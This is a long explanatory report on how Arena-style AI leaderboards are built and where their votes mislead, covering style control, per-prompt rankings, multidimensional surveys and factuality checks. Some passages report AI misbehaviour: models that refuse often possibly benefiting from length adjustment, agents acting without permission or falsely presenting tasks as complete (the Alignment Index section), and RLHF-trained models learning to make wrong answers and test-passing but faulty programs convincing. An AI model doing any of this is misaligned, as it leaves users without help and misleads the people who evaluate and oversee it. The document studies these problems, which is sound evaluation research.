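The error could be large enough to change the rankings. If half the length weight reflects better content, a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its rival's loses about 22 points that it earned. In November 2026, only about 20 points separated first place from fifth. Leading models probably differ by less than one standard deviation in average length, but even a quarter of a standard deviation shifts two models by 11 points relative to each other, more than the gap between first and second.

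Style control could also raise the ranking of models that often refuse requests. Refusals are usually short, so when one loses a vote, the adjustment may attribute part of the loss to its length, even though the user was unhappy about getting no help. This may have contributed to Claude's rise in 2024. LMSYS did not test that possibility, but it mentioned that the formula could include words associated with refusals.

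A single set of weights also hides differences in what people prefer. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) modelled LMArena votes the way economists model demand for competing products. Voters' tastes differed mainly over style, such as readability, wordiness, tone and formatting. A user who wants a quick answer and one who wants a detailed explanation may therefore disagree even if both vote sensibly. Caoui also found that a model's perceived quality was strongly associated with its benchmark results and reasoning ability, which is evidence that Arena votes reflect more than presentation.

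Voters' preference for longer answers seems to have persisted. The weight on length was 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, and LMArena later described its style weights as "fairly stable" in data up to July 2025. This stability makes the adjustment more dependable, but voters could keep preferring longer answers either because the length misleads them or because those answers are more useful.

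### Changing style on purpose

Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment, by reformatting an answer without changing its claims and letting voters choose between the two versions without knowing which was which. Arena's normal battles don't do this, because they randomise which models meet but not the style of their answers. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials on length and formatting. In April 2025, LMArena still described its analysis of tone as observational.

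For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had a model write answers with deliberate flaws, which crowd workers, experts and model judges then compared. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This is stronger evidence of a harmful preference than a regression weight, because the researchers knew which answers contained errors. The study still doesn't isolate the effect of length, since very short answers usually also leave out content. Its judges also weren't Arena users voting on their own questions.

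A clean test of formatting would need few votes by Arena's standards. If a change in style gave one version a 56% chance of winning, about 500 decided votes would detect the effect four times out of five. Detecting an effect as small as the one estimated for lists, a 50.8% win rate, would take about 33,000 votes, still a tiny share of those on the text leaderboard.

Length is harder to test, because it is hard to shorten an answer much without removing something useful. Changing one trait can also change another. Judging by the title of *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026), a model that writes more concisely may also seem less expert. The researchers would therefore have to check each pair of versions for differences in content and in other aspects of style.

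Replacing the voters with AI judges would not solve the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that these judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment (how well a model does what people want).

### Traits outside the adjustment

Style control removes the reward only for the traits it measures. The original version counts lists and bold text, but not line breaks, confident wording or flattery. LMArena has published the code, so developers can see which traits it covers and work on the others instead. Length and formatting probably explain only part of the gap between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, because the Arena version still ranked fifth under style control.

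If style control overestimates how much length itself sways voters, a model that writes shorter answers gains more points from the adjustment than it loses in votes. A developer could then raise its model's rating by making the answers terse, even if users would have preferred more explanation. Style control also doesn't protect against false votes, since the rigging that Min and colleagues simulated still worked on a leaderboard that controlled for length.

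Arena could control for more traits, but it would have to decide whether each one counts as style, which LMSYS acknowledged is partly a matter of interpretation. A friendly tone adds little to a correction of Python code, but it may be much of what a grieving person needs from an answer. If the formula removes the effect of tone from both votes in the same way, it removes an irrelevant advantage from the coding answer but part of the quality of the answer to the grieving person.

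## Ways to break one vote into several qualities

A vote for a comforting reply and a vote for a correct piece of Python code look the same in the ranking, and collecting more votes would not reveal the reasons behind them. Suppose that several qualities, or dimensions, add up to an answer's appeal. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_k \beta_k\,(q_{A,k}-q_{B,k})}}$$

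where $q_{A,k}$ is how good A's answer is on dimension $k$ and $\beta_k$ is how much voters care about that dimension. The votes reveal only the total. A 35-point lead could consist of 60 points for better accuracy minus 25 for a colder tone, or of 45 points for warmth minus 10 for worse accuracy. Extra votes make the 35 more precise but can't decide between the two explanations. Researchers therefore need other information, and they have looked for it in the prompts, in further questions to the voters, in the text of the answers and in what users and models do afterwards.

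### Rankings for one kind of prompt

The simplest method is to sort the prompts into categories, such as mathematics or creative writing, and compute a separate ranking from the battles in each. In 2025 LMArena added eight rankings by occupational field, including one for medicine and healthcare. It also singled out expert-level prompts, which made up 5.5% of all prompts.

Each category has fewer votes than the whole, so its ratings are less certain. If a model's 1,000 evenly matched battles fall equally into ten categories, each has 100, and the margin of error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, from 21 points either way to about 68. Reducing it to 21 points in every category would take 10,000 battles in total.

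The next table also includes an average model on the November 2026 text leaderboard, where 9.2 million votes on 427 models come to about 43,000 battles per model. Its figures use the 2025 shares of expert prompts and of prompts about SQL, a database language, which may have changed since.

| Battles used | Margin for a new model with 1,000 battles | Margin for an average model |
|---|---|---|
| All | ±21 points | ±3 points |
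| One of ten equal categories | ±68 | ±10 |
| Expert prompts (5.5%) | ±92 | ±14 |
| SQL prompts (0.6%) | too few to rank | ±42 |

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the source of the SQL figure, estimates that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes in its category. Even 5,000 votes would separate only models that are far apart. Spread across the 130 models in the paper's data, they would give each model about 77 battles and a margin of error of about 78 points. Comparing one model's performance in two subjects is harder still, because both ratings have errors. With 100 battles in each subject, the margin of error on the difference is about 96 points.

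Even a precise category ranking measures preference. A ranking on medical prompts shows which models people prefer when they ask about medicine. These may not be the most accurate models, because someone who asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects usually can't check the answer.

Suppose model A answers 95% of medical questions correctly and model B 85%, with independent mistakes. B writes more appealingly, so voters who see no difference in accuracy choose it 56% of the time. When exactly one answer is wrong, 20% of voters notice the error and pick the correct answer. B then wins 54.8% of battles and ranks about 33 points above A, despite being less accurate. B would stay ahead until voters noticed about 98% of these errors, because in more than 80% of battles both answers are right or both are wrong, and voters choose by presentation.

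### A ranking for a single prompt

Frick and colleagues, a Berkeley group that includes Arena's three founders, found a way to avoid splitting the votes. Their method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, trains a language model to read a prompt and predict how every other model would rank on it. The formula is the usual one, except that each strength now depends on the prompt $z$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A(z)-\theta_B(z))}}$$

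The ordinary ranking is the special case in which $\theta$ is the same for all prompts.

The group started with small open models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters. It replaced the part of each that predicts the next word with one that produces a strength for each of 130 models, then trained them on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. The resulting program learns from votes on similar prompts, so it can rate models on a prompt about joining database tables without thousands of votes on that exact topic. To rank models over a set of prompts, such as a company's past questions, the program predicts the votes on each prompt and fits one Bradley–Terry model to the predictions.

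On 41,507 battles left out of its training data, the program predicted votes much better than the overall ranking did. Its best version improved on the overall ranking by several times as much as that ranking improves on a coin toss. Knowing what a user asks therefore helps a great deal in predicting which model will win. For instance, the program predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini would be much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic but much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story.

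The group also tested the predictions on the live site in January 2025 by entering a router, a program that sends each prompt to whichever of 34 models has the highest predicted strength. It collected 8,616 votes on four versions of the router. The best version scored 1,389, 25 points above the strongest single model. Arena launched its own router, Max, in February 2026.

Another test used LiveBench, a benchmark of 1,000 questions with checkable answers. The largest router scored 59.3, higher than any of the models it could choose from. This is evidence that votes contain some information about correctness. But a router can score well by learning that one model is generally good at mathematics, even if voters didn't catch particular errors.

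Prompt-to-Leaderboard makes its predictions from the prompt without using the answers, so it can predict that a model will win on a medical question, but not whether accuracy, length or a reassuring tone will be the reason. Its predictions for rare prompts also depend on how well it generalises from more common ones, and rare prompts have the fewest votes to check those predictions against.

One version of the method does make use of "both are bad" votes, which the main ranking can treat only as ties. Frick and colleagues add an imaginary bad model with a fixed strength of zero, so that

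$$P(\text{both bad})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_A}+e^{\beta_B}}$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' strengths on that prompt. If both strengths are 0, a third of voters should reject both answers. If both are 2.2, about one in twenty should. The strengths then show how satisfactory a model is in absolute terms as well as how it compares with others, although only in the eyes of the voters.

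### Asking people about each dimension

The most direct way to learn why someone prefers an answer is to ask. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) did this with 23,404 people in the United States and Britain for their HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work at Prolific, which recruits paid participants for studies and so gains if people distrust rankings built on volunteers' votes.

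Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once. Participants had to send at least three messages, and the median conversation had six turns, compared with an average of 1.3 in Arena's early data. They then chose the better model, or a tie, on each of four dimensions and overall. This produced 119,890 verdicts on 28 models.

The dimensions were core task performance and reasoning; communication style and presentation; how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation; and trust, ethics and safety. People found some of them much harder to judge than others.

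| Question | Share of ties |
|---|---|
| Overall winner | 10% |
| Communication style and presentation | 17–20%, depending on age group |
| Core task performance and reasoning | 32% at ages 18–34, 39% at 55 and over |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |

To use the ties, the researchers fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model with a third outcome:

$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}$$

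Here $\eta$ is one model's advantage over the other, and $\nu$ measures how readily people declare a tie on that dimension. For evenly matched models, the chance of a tie is $\nu/(2+\nu)$, so a 65% tie rate means $\nu$ is about 3.7, and a 10% rate means it is about 0.2.

Splitting the vote also leaves fewer decided verdicts on some questions, because more of the answers are ties. The participants made about 24,000 comparisons, which gave the average model roughly 1,500 decided verdicts on the overall question but only about 600 on trust and safety.

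Petrova and colleagues acknowledge two plausible explanations for the 65%. The models may be about equally safe, or the conversations may rarely have tested safety. The second seems likely to explain much of it, since people chose their own topics and 71.5% of conversations were requests for information. Someone who asks two chatbots for a pasta recipe learns little about their ethics. The researchers recommend testing these qualities with purpose-built scenarios, such as requests for high-stakes advice.

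Some models' ranks varied by dimension. Grok 3 came second on task performance but eighth on both communication and adaptiveness. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second on adaptiveness, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of really being the best. According to the paper's results section, it also came first on every dimension, but according to the discussion section, a DeepSeek model led on communication.

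The groups also ranked the models differently. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium was first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over; in Britain it fell from second to tenth. Part of this is chance, because each of the study's 22 groups made only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, or 130 to 190 per model. That gives margins of error of 50 to 60 points before the statistical model pools the data. But the groups were of similar size, so chance alone should have moved the ranks about as much for politics and ethnicity as for age.

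More votes may not help every group equally. By the time of *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), HUMAINE had 174,000 votes on 33 models. Across the 15 models that the paper analysed, one ethnic group had 14,266 votes and another had 1,392, so the smaller group's margins of error would be about three times as wide.

HUMAINE covers two countries. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is earlier and more international, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries and 8,011 conversations with 21 models. It links each participant's background and stated values to their ratings, which include separate scores for qualities such as factuality and creativity. PRISM gives a better picture than HUMAINE of who disagrees and about what, but it has far too few conversations to rank today's hundreds of models on every quality.

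### The halo effect

Asking about each quality separately helps only if voters judge each one independently. Because of the halo effect, people who like an answer tend to rate it highly on everything, including qualities they haven't checked. For example, a voter who likes a reply's friendly tone may also rate it as more accurate.

Petrova and colleagues concluded from HUMAINE's pilot study that people don't seem to make fine distinctions between many of the qualities they rate. In the study, 514 Americans each completed six everyday tasks, such as planning meals, with six different models and rated each conversation on 30 scales. The researchers expected five underlying qualities, but when they fitted a statistical model with these five, the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so the ratings contained no usable difference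 between the two. The researchers settled on four broader qualities instead. Ratings of trust and safety were more distinct than the rest but still rose and fell with ratings of general performance.

This doesn't prove a halo effect, because a model that reasons well usually also completes tasks well, so honest ratings would be correlated too. The ties in the main study are evidence against a halo effect. People who chose an overall winner often called a tie on trust, so they can't have simply copied their overall verdict onto every question. A halo effect could still have influenced the 35% who did choose a winner on trust, and anyone could use HUMAINE's published data to count how often that choice matched their overall winner.

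An experiment like the one proposed for formatting could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would write a warm and a neutral version of the same answer and ask people which is more accurate. Without a halo effect, most people should call it a tie and the rest should split evenly. Detecting a 56% win rate would take 500 votes that pick a winner, or roughly 1,400 comparisons if 65% end in ties. A site of Arena's size could collect that many quickly.

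An easier test is to have one group judge only accuracy and another judge only tone, on the same pairs of answers. If the accuracy and tone ratings agree much less than when one person gives both, after allowing for ordinary disagreement between raters, the extra agreement came from the rater rather than the answers. For accuracy, researchers can also check the facts and see whether people overlook more errors in the answers they like.

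### Labelling the answers afterwards

Researchers can still analyze old votes for which voters were not asked about separate qualities. A model judge labels which answer in each pair is, for example, friendlier or more careful, and a regression then relates these labels to the votes. Style control uses the same technique, but with measures such as the number of headings instead of a judge's labels.

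Researchers needn't choose the labels in advance. In *VibeCheck* (2024), Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues had a language model read pairs of answers and propose traits on which two models differed. A panel of model judges then scored each pair on each trait. In comparisons with GPT-4, the method described Llama 3 70B as friendly, funny and somewhat controversial. The traits identified which model had written an answer with 80% accuracy and predicted the human vote with 61% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. They are therefore much better at telling models apart than at predicting what voters prefer. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a related toolkit by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, measures which personality traits people reward in different collections of feedback, including Arena's.

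Like style control, this method finds associations, not causes. It has the added problem that judges make mistakes. Suppose people choose the more accurate answer 60% of the time, and a judge identifies the more accurate answer in 80% of battles. The answer the judge labels more accurate will then win only 56% of the time, so a real 10-point advantage over chance looks like 6 points. If the regression also includes length, which a program counts without error, it will tend to attribute some of accuracy's advantage to length.

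Some judges also err in favour of particular models. According to Arena (2026), AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. A judge from one developer could therefore rate that developer's models higher on every good quality, which would look like a halo effect.

A label that hardly varies is useless for explaining votes. HUMAINE used GPT-4.1 to score the conversations, with instructions to grade strictly and use the whole scale. GPT-4.1 still rated 92.6% of them as achieving the user's goal. HUMAINE used such scores only to describe the data and kept them out of the rankings.

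### Measuring what happens in a task

Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026, gives each user one agent rather than two, draws the agent's main model at random and records what happens. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. Comparing two agents side by side is a lot to ask of a visitor, because each may take half an hour to build a website.

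This is a randomised trial, like those for new drugs. Chance decides who gets which model, so the models face similar users and tasks on average. For an outcome $Y$, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the effect of model $m$ among $M$ models is

$$\tau_m=E[Y\mid m]-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}E[Y\mid j]$$

where $E$ means the average over sessions. A model that succeeds in 70% of tasks when the average model succeeds in 60% has an effect of 10 percentage points. Arena calculates an effect for each of several signals and averages them, giving recent sessions more weight. The same design could compare tools or other software around the model, but so far the rankings compare only the main models.

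The signals have changed a good deal in half a year, according to Arena's changelog and Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026).

| Signal at launch | What it recorded | Position after the update of November 18, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user pressed "approve" or "disapprove" | Renamed Task Completion |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages | Kept |
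| Steerability | Whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it | Counts every turn that Arena can judge, including those that needed no correction |
| Bash recovery | How long the agent took to recover from a failed command | Became Bash Reliability, the rate of failed commands |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that didn't exist | Retired, because leading models now rarely do this |

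The old steerability signal could score models unfairly even though the random draw balanced their sessions. Suppose model A makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 tasks and fixes 60 of them when corrected, while model B makes 400 and fixes 320. B scores higher, with 80% against 60%, but leaves twice as many mistakes unfixed. The signal counted only sessions with a correction, and the models influenced which sessions those were. Arena gave essentially this reason for the change in September, and found the same flaw in the bash signal, which gave no credit for flawless work.

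Since November, Arena has combined the signals into an overall Agent Arena Index and six narrower indexes for areas such as coding, chat and tool use. It now scores models against a fixed set of established models, so a model's score no longer drops just because better ones arrive. On November 22, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and about 1.06 million sessions.

| Model (highest setting) | Coding Index | Task Completion in coding |
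|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 (1st) | 1,338 (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 (2nd) | 1,334 (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 (3rd) | 1,346 (1st) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 (6th) | 1,277 (7th) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,279 (8th) | 1,298 (5th) |

Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points, but Sonnet 5.5 was slightly ahead on Task Completion, so Fable's lead must come from the other signals, which were praise, steerability and reliable use of the command line. A buyer who cares mainly about finished tasks can see this in the separate scores but couldn't see it in a single vote.

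These signals still partly reflect users' taste. Task Completion depends on users pressing a button, and a user may approve code with a fault they haven't found. People who press it may also differ from those who leave without responding, and a bad agent may cause more people to leave. Praise is even closer to an ordinary vote, because a polite, confident agent may get more of it for the same work.

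### Failures that users don't notice

In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures how often an agent acts without permission, attributes to the user something they didn't say or choose, or falsely presents a task as complete. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top and that Opus 5.5 was sixth.

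At first the index relied on users' objections to find failures. Since November 17, model judges have reviewed each sampled session in full, including the agent's use of tools, so they can find failures the user never saw. The judges come from several laboratories, and Arena counts a failure only when a majority agree, which is a sensible response to judges' preference for their own models.

Written principles settle the unclear cases. If a user asks whether a newsletter has been scheduled and the agent schedules it, the agent has acted without permission, because a question isn't an instruction. If the user asks for slides covering everything in their notes and the agent leaves out one of eight points without saying so, that counts as deceptive completion. The second rule is debatable, since the agent may have overlooked the point. The index counts misleading results, so a high rate doesn't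 show that a model meant to deceive.

The new method found more failures in most models, but according to Releasebot's copy of the announcement, the rankings stayed broadly the same. The failure rates therefore depend heavily on what Arena counts as a failure, and the order of the models is safer to rely on.

Majority voting removes only the mistakes that most of the judges don't share. If three judges each err in 10% of sessions and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong in 2.8%. If they all misread the same sessions, it is still wrong in 10%. Arena could measure these shared errors by having people review a random sample of sessions, including ones the judges had passed. The index also covers only agents at work, so it doesn't measure whether a chatbot's answer is abusive or helps someone in distress.

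## What votes reveal about factual accuracy

A vote can show which of two models is more accurate only if voters notice errors. Suppose model A makes an error in 20% of its answers and model B in 10%, and voters catch one error in five and otherwise choose at random. Only A is wrong in 18% of battles and only B in 8%, so accuracy favours B in a net 10% of battles. Voters see the difference in a fifth of those, which turns 2% of all battles from coin tosses into wins for B. B therefore wins 51% of the time. More generally, if the error rates are $e_A$ and $e_B$ and voters catch a share $c$ of errors, then

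$$P(B \text{ beats } A)=\frac12+\frac{c\,(e_A-e_B)}{2}$$

Model B makes half as many errors as Model A but leads by only 7 rating points. If voters caught every error, the lead would be 35 points. A slight preference for A's style could erase the 7-point lead. By LMSYS's 2024 estimate, it would be enough for A's answers to be about a sixth of a standard deviation longer than B's.

### How many errors people catch

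In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked paid crowdworkers to mark factual errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by the models of the time, and told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The three researchers then checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, the workers marked errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers and the researchers in 20.3%, so the workers caught about one in five of the answers with errors.

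Confident wording made the workers miss more errors. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write either authoritatively or as if unsure. The workers marked errors in 2.2% of the authoritative answers, while the researchers found errors in 24.6%. For the cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so chance could explain the difference between their 20.3% and 24.6%, but not the gap between those rates and the workers'.

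People did better in two newer, smaller studies. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one answer of each pair. Three annotators preferred the other answer 76.8% of the time on average, excluding ties. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people each compared 12 pairs with the relevant background material in front of them. They called 39 of the 96 comparisons ties, and in 41 of the other 57 they chose the answer that a model judge rated more correct.

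If voters who miss an error choose at random, and a share $s$ of all voters pick the more accurate answer, the catch rate is $2s-1$. The last column uses the formula to estimate roughly how far model B would lead model A at that catch rate.

| Test | Result | Catch rate | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative answers, 2023 | Workers marked 2.2%, researchers 24.6% | 9% | 3 points |
| Ordinary answers, 2023 | Workers marked 4.3%, researchers 20.3% | 21% | 7 points |
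| Cautious answers, 2023 | Workers marked 7.1%, researchers 12.5% | 57% | 20 points |
| Planted errors, 2025 | 76.8% chose the better answer | 54% | 19 points |
| Background material shown, 2026 | 41 right, 16 wrong, 39 ties | 26% | 9 points |

Most of these rates are probably too high. The first three assume that every answer the workers marked really contained an error, and the fourth leaves out ties. The people studied also weren't Arena voters, who are unpaid and aren't told to look for errors. One in five is a plausible rate for Arena voters, but it is an assumption.

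People rarely miss a plainly useless answer. Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer to a different question, and their workers rated it lower more than 97% of the time. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a voting site that ran for four days at an AI conference and online, where voters passed 100 of 102 such checks. Visitors to a research conference may be more careful than the public, but the low catch rates for factual errors are probably due more to the errors being hard to see than to people clicking blindly.

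The swapped answers also provide evidence of a halo effect. Workers marked them as less factual, even though an answer to the wrong question can still be true and workers had been instructed to judge truth separately from relevance.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations and found 12 answers with factual claims, and 9 of those answers contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes. Another user, who had asked about the safety of COVID vaccines, dismissed the correct replies as propaganda, so people can notice a claim and still misjudge it.

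The harshest estimate comes from Surge AI, a company that disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it reviewed. In one example, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The voter could have caught this error with simple arithmetic, since the areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. But Surge sells human evaluations of AI and did not explain how it chose or judged the votes. Its disagreement also doesn't prove that a vote was wrong. The Berkeley graduate students who rechecked Arena votes in 2024 disagreed with at most 27% of them.

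### Well-argued wrong answers

Developers also use votes to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a program called a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

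Researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to answer two-choice questions about long passages, using a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Paid evaluators then saw the passage, the model's answer and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which choice was right. After the training, evaluators approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the model was hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, to 70.2%.

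In a second task, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards. The reward here came from two simple tests rather than from Arena votes. The model learned to write tangled programs that passed the few easy tests the students tried.

The training part of the passage experiment had serious flaws. According to *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts critique by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, the code cut passages to about a tenth of their average length. That left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When the critics supplied the full passages,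 a newer model and a prompt to reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The original result is therefore weak evidence that training on Arena votes makes a properly equipped model misleading.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, and their objections affect it much less. Regardless of how the model learned to argue, people accepted most of its wrong answers, even though they had the source passage and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. They had only three minutes, far too little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and would probably have done better with more. But Arena voters often have no source to check, and few are likely to spend longer than three minutes.

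### Citations that don't support the claim

Links to sources should make errors easier to catch, but voters may also treat the links themselves as a sign of accuracy. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied this using 12,652 votes on models that search the web and cite the pages they find. Answers with more citations won more often.

For about 800 conversations, the team had a Gemini model compare each claim with the page cited for it and label the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The researchers then added the number of citations of each type to the Bradley–Terry formula, as style control does with length. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If the researchers normalised the counts in the usual way, an answer one standard deviation ahead on either of these counts would win about 57% of battles between equal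 models. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Voters did not penalise irrelevant citations, but as with length, the weights don't prove that voters chose answers because of their citations. The result is also more about sourcing than truth, because a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a different pattern in answers to research questions. An answer's win rate fell by 10.1 percentage points when its citations didn't match its reference list and by 6.5 points when it had more citations, but rose by 11.7 points when its citations were more varied. The two studies are consistent if people penalize the faults they can see. A reader can spot a citation that is missing from the reference list without leaving the answer, but has to open the link and read the page to tell that a source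 is irrelevant. People who judge research answers may also care more about references than the average visitor to a search site.

### Ratings compared with answer keys

Miroyan and colleagues also gave ten of the search models the same 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with known answers. The correlation between accuracy and win rate was 0.58, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

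| Model with web search | Share of votes won | Accuracy on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 90.6% |
| Sonar Pro, high search setting | 63.7% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.7% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.3% | 91.2% |

The clearest exception is GPT-4o mini, which was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro but won less than half as often. However, all ten models scored between 89% and 93%, and much of that spread could be chance. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the standard deviation between the models was only 1.4. A harder test could have given a much higher or lower correlation.

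If voters checked facts, their votes on factual questions should correlate more strongly with SimpleQA scores than their other votes do. In the published scores, the correlation is 0.47 for votes on requests to look up or combine information and 0.66 for all other votes. With only ten models, that difference means little, but it doesn't support the idea that voters judged factual questions by accuracy.

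Arena published a much larger comparison in July 2026. It used AI search agents instead of an answer key to check over 2 million claims from about 130,000 battles on the text site and 40,000 on the search site. Models' preference and factual accuracy scores had only a weak positive correlation, and Arena called the two "largely orthogonal", meaning almost independent.

The exceptions were grouped by developer. OpenAI's and xAI's models mostly held their position or rose as accuracy was given more weight, while Anthropic's and Google's held or fell. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply. Preference scores had risen over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's main models had also become steadily more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025.

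In the fact-check, answers on the text site contained an average of five checkable claims, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors occurred at random, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim ($1-0.87^5=0.50$). The real share is likely lower because errors probably cluster in difficult answers. Still, in many battles both answers must contain mistakes, and the voter has to decide which are worse.

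Even a perfect ranking of models by accuracy would be little help in judging whether a particular answer is accurate. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used Arena's published battles and found that more capable models are more accurate on average, but that most of the variation in accuracy is between answers from the same model. According to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, describes its ranking as a measure of preference, not accuracy.

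### Where votes do carry information

The best evidence in favour of voters comes from an experiment by Miroyan and colleagues, who put two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without web search, into ordinary Arena battles. They hid the citations so that links could not sway voters. The two versions did about equally well over 544 battles, but voters preferred the version with search on requests to look up a fact. A difference that large would occur by chance about once in 80 times. On the search site, where users expect current information, the version without search also lost to other models with search, by 126 votes to 90.

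Voters may have rewarded the searching model for being more specific rather than for being right, since its answers tended to contain more exact dates, names and figures. But voters could also recognise an answer that was out of date or avoided the question. Style also influenced them less on factual lookups, where the weight on length was 0.156, compared with 0.334 across all search votes.

Votes are therefore most informative when an error is visible in the answer, or when the user knows the subject or can test the result quickly. A programmer can run a short script, and someone asking about their own town will notice a wrong street name. Testing works less well once a program passes the obvious tests, as the program-judging experiment showed. Votes are least informative about obscure facts, details buried in long answers, and sources that nobody opens. Arena found the lowest accuracy in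 legal and government questions, which most users probably can't check either.

### Adding accuracy to the ranking

The most developed remedy is to check facts separately and combine the result with the votes. Arena does this in an optional version of its text and search rankings. AI agents extract the claims that they can check on the web and estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average wins a "factuality battle", and a larger gap counts as a stronger win. Arena then looks for the ratings $\theta$ that best fit both kinds of result, by minimising, apart from a small technical term,

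$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}}(\theta)+w\,L_{\text{facts}}(\theta)$$

where each $L$ measures how badly the ratings fit one kind of result and $w$ is the weight on accuracy, which Arena sets to 25%. For models that are close together, the combined lead is roughly three quarters of the lead in votes plus one quarter of the lead in accuracy. A model that is 20 points ahead on votes and 60 behind on accuracy would end up level.

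This measures errors directly, which neither votes nor style control can do. Its main weakness is that it treats all claims alike, so a wrong release date counts as much as a wrong drug dose. It also averages over claims, so an answer with a single true claim beats an answer with nine true claims and one false one. If only one answer makes claims and they are mostly true, the battle counts as a tie, so a model loses nothing on accuracy by making no claims. Arena relies on the votes to penalize such evasive answers.

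Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) admits that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find useful. The ranking also leaves out false statements a model makes about its own work, such as claiming to have run tests, though the agent rankings partly cover these. Users must turn on the factuality adjustment in a menu, so the ranking most people see still relies on voters to judge accuracy.

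Asking voters to mark false claims would be cheaper but less reliable. The crowdworkers in 2023 were paid to do this and instructed to search, but still missed most of the errors. Fact-checkers could use the marks to decide where to look, but the lack of a mark would be little evidence that a claim is true. Asking before the vote would also change the votes. When Hosking and colleagues had people look for specific errors first, those people's overall scores followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had only rated quality. Arena could avoid this by asking after the vote.

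Experts catch more, but they are slow. At the Berkeley students' pace of about four minutes per battle, checking 130,000 battles would take about 8,700 hours. Experts also can't always tell what the user wanted. In a check of 100 search battles, three experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time when neither the experts nor the voters called a tie. Their time would be better spent reviewing a random sample of the automatic fact-checks, as people could also do for the Alignment Index.

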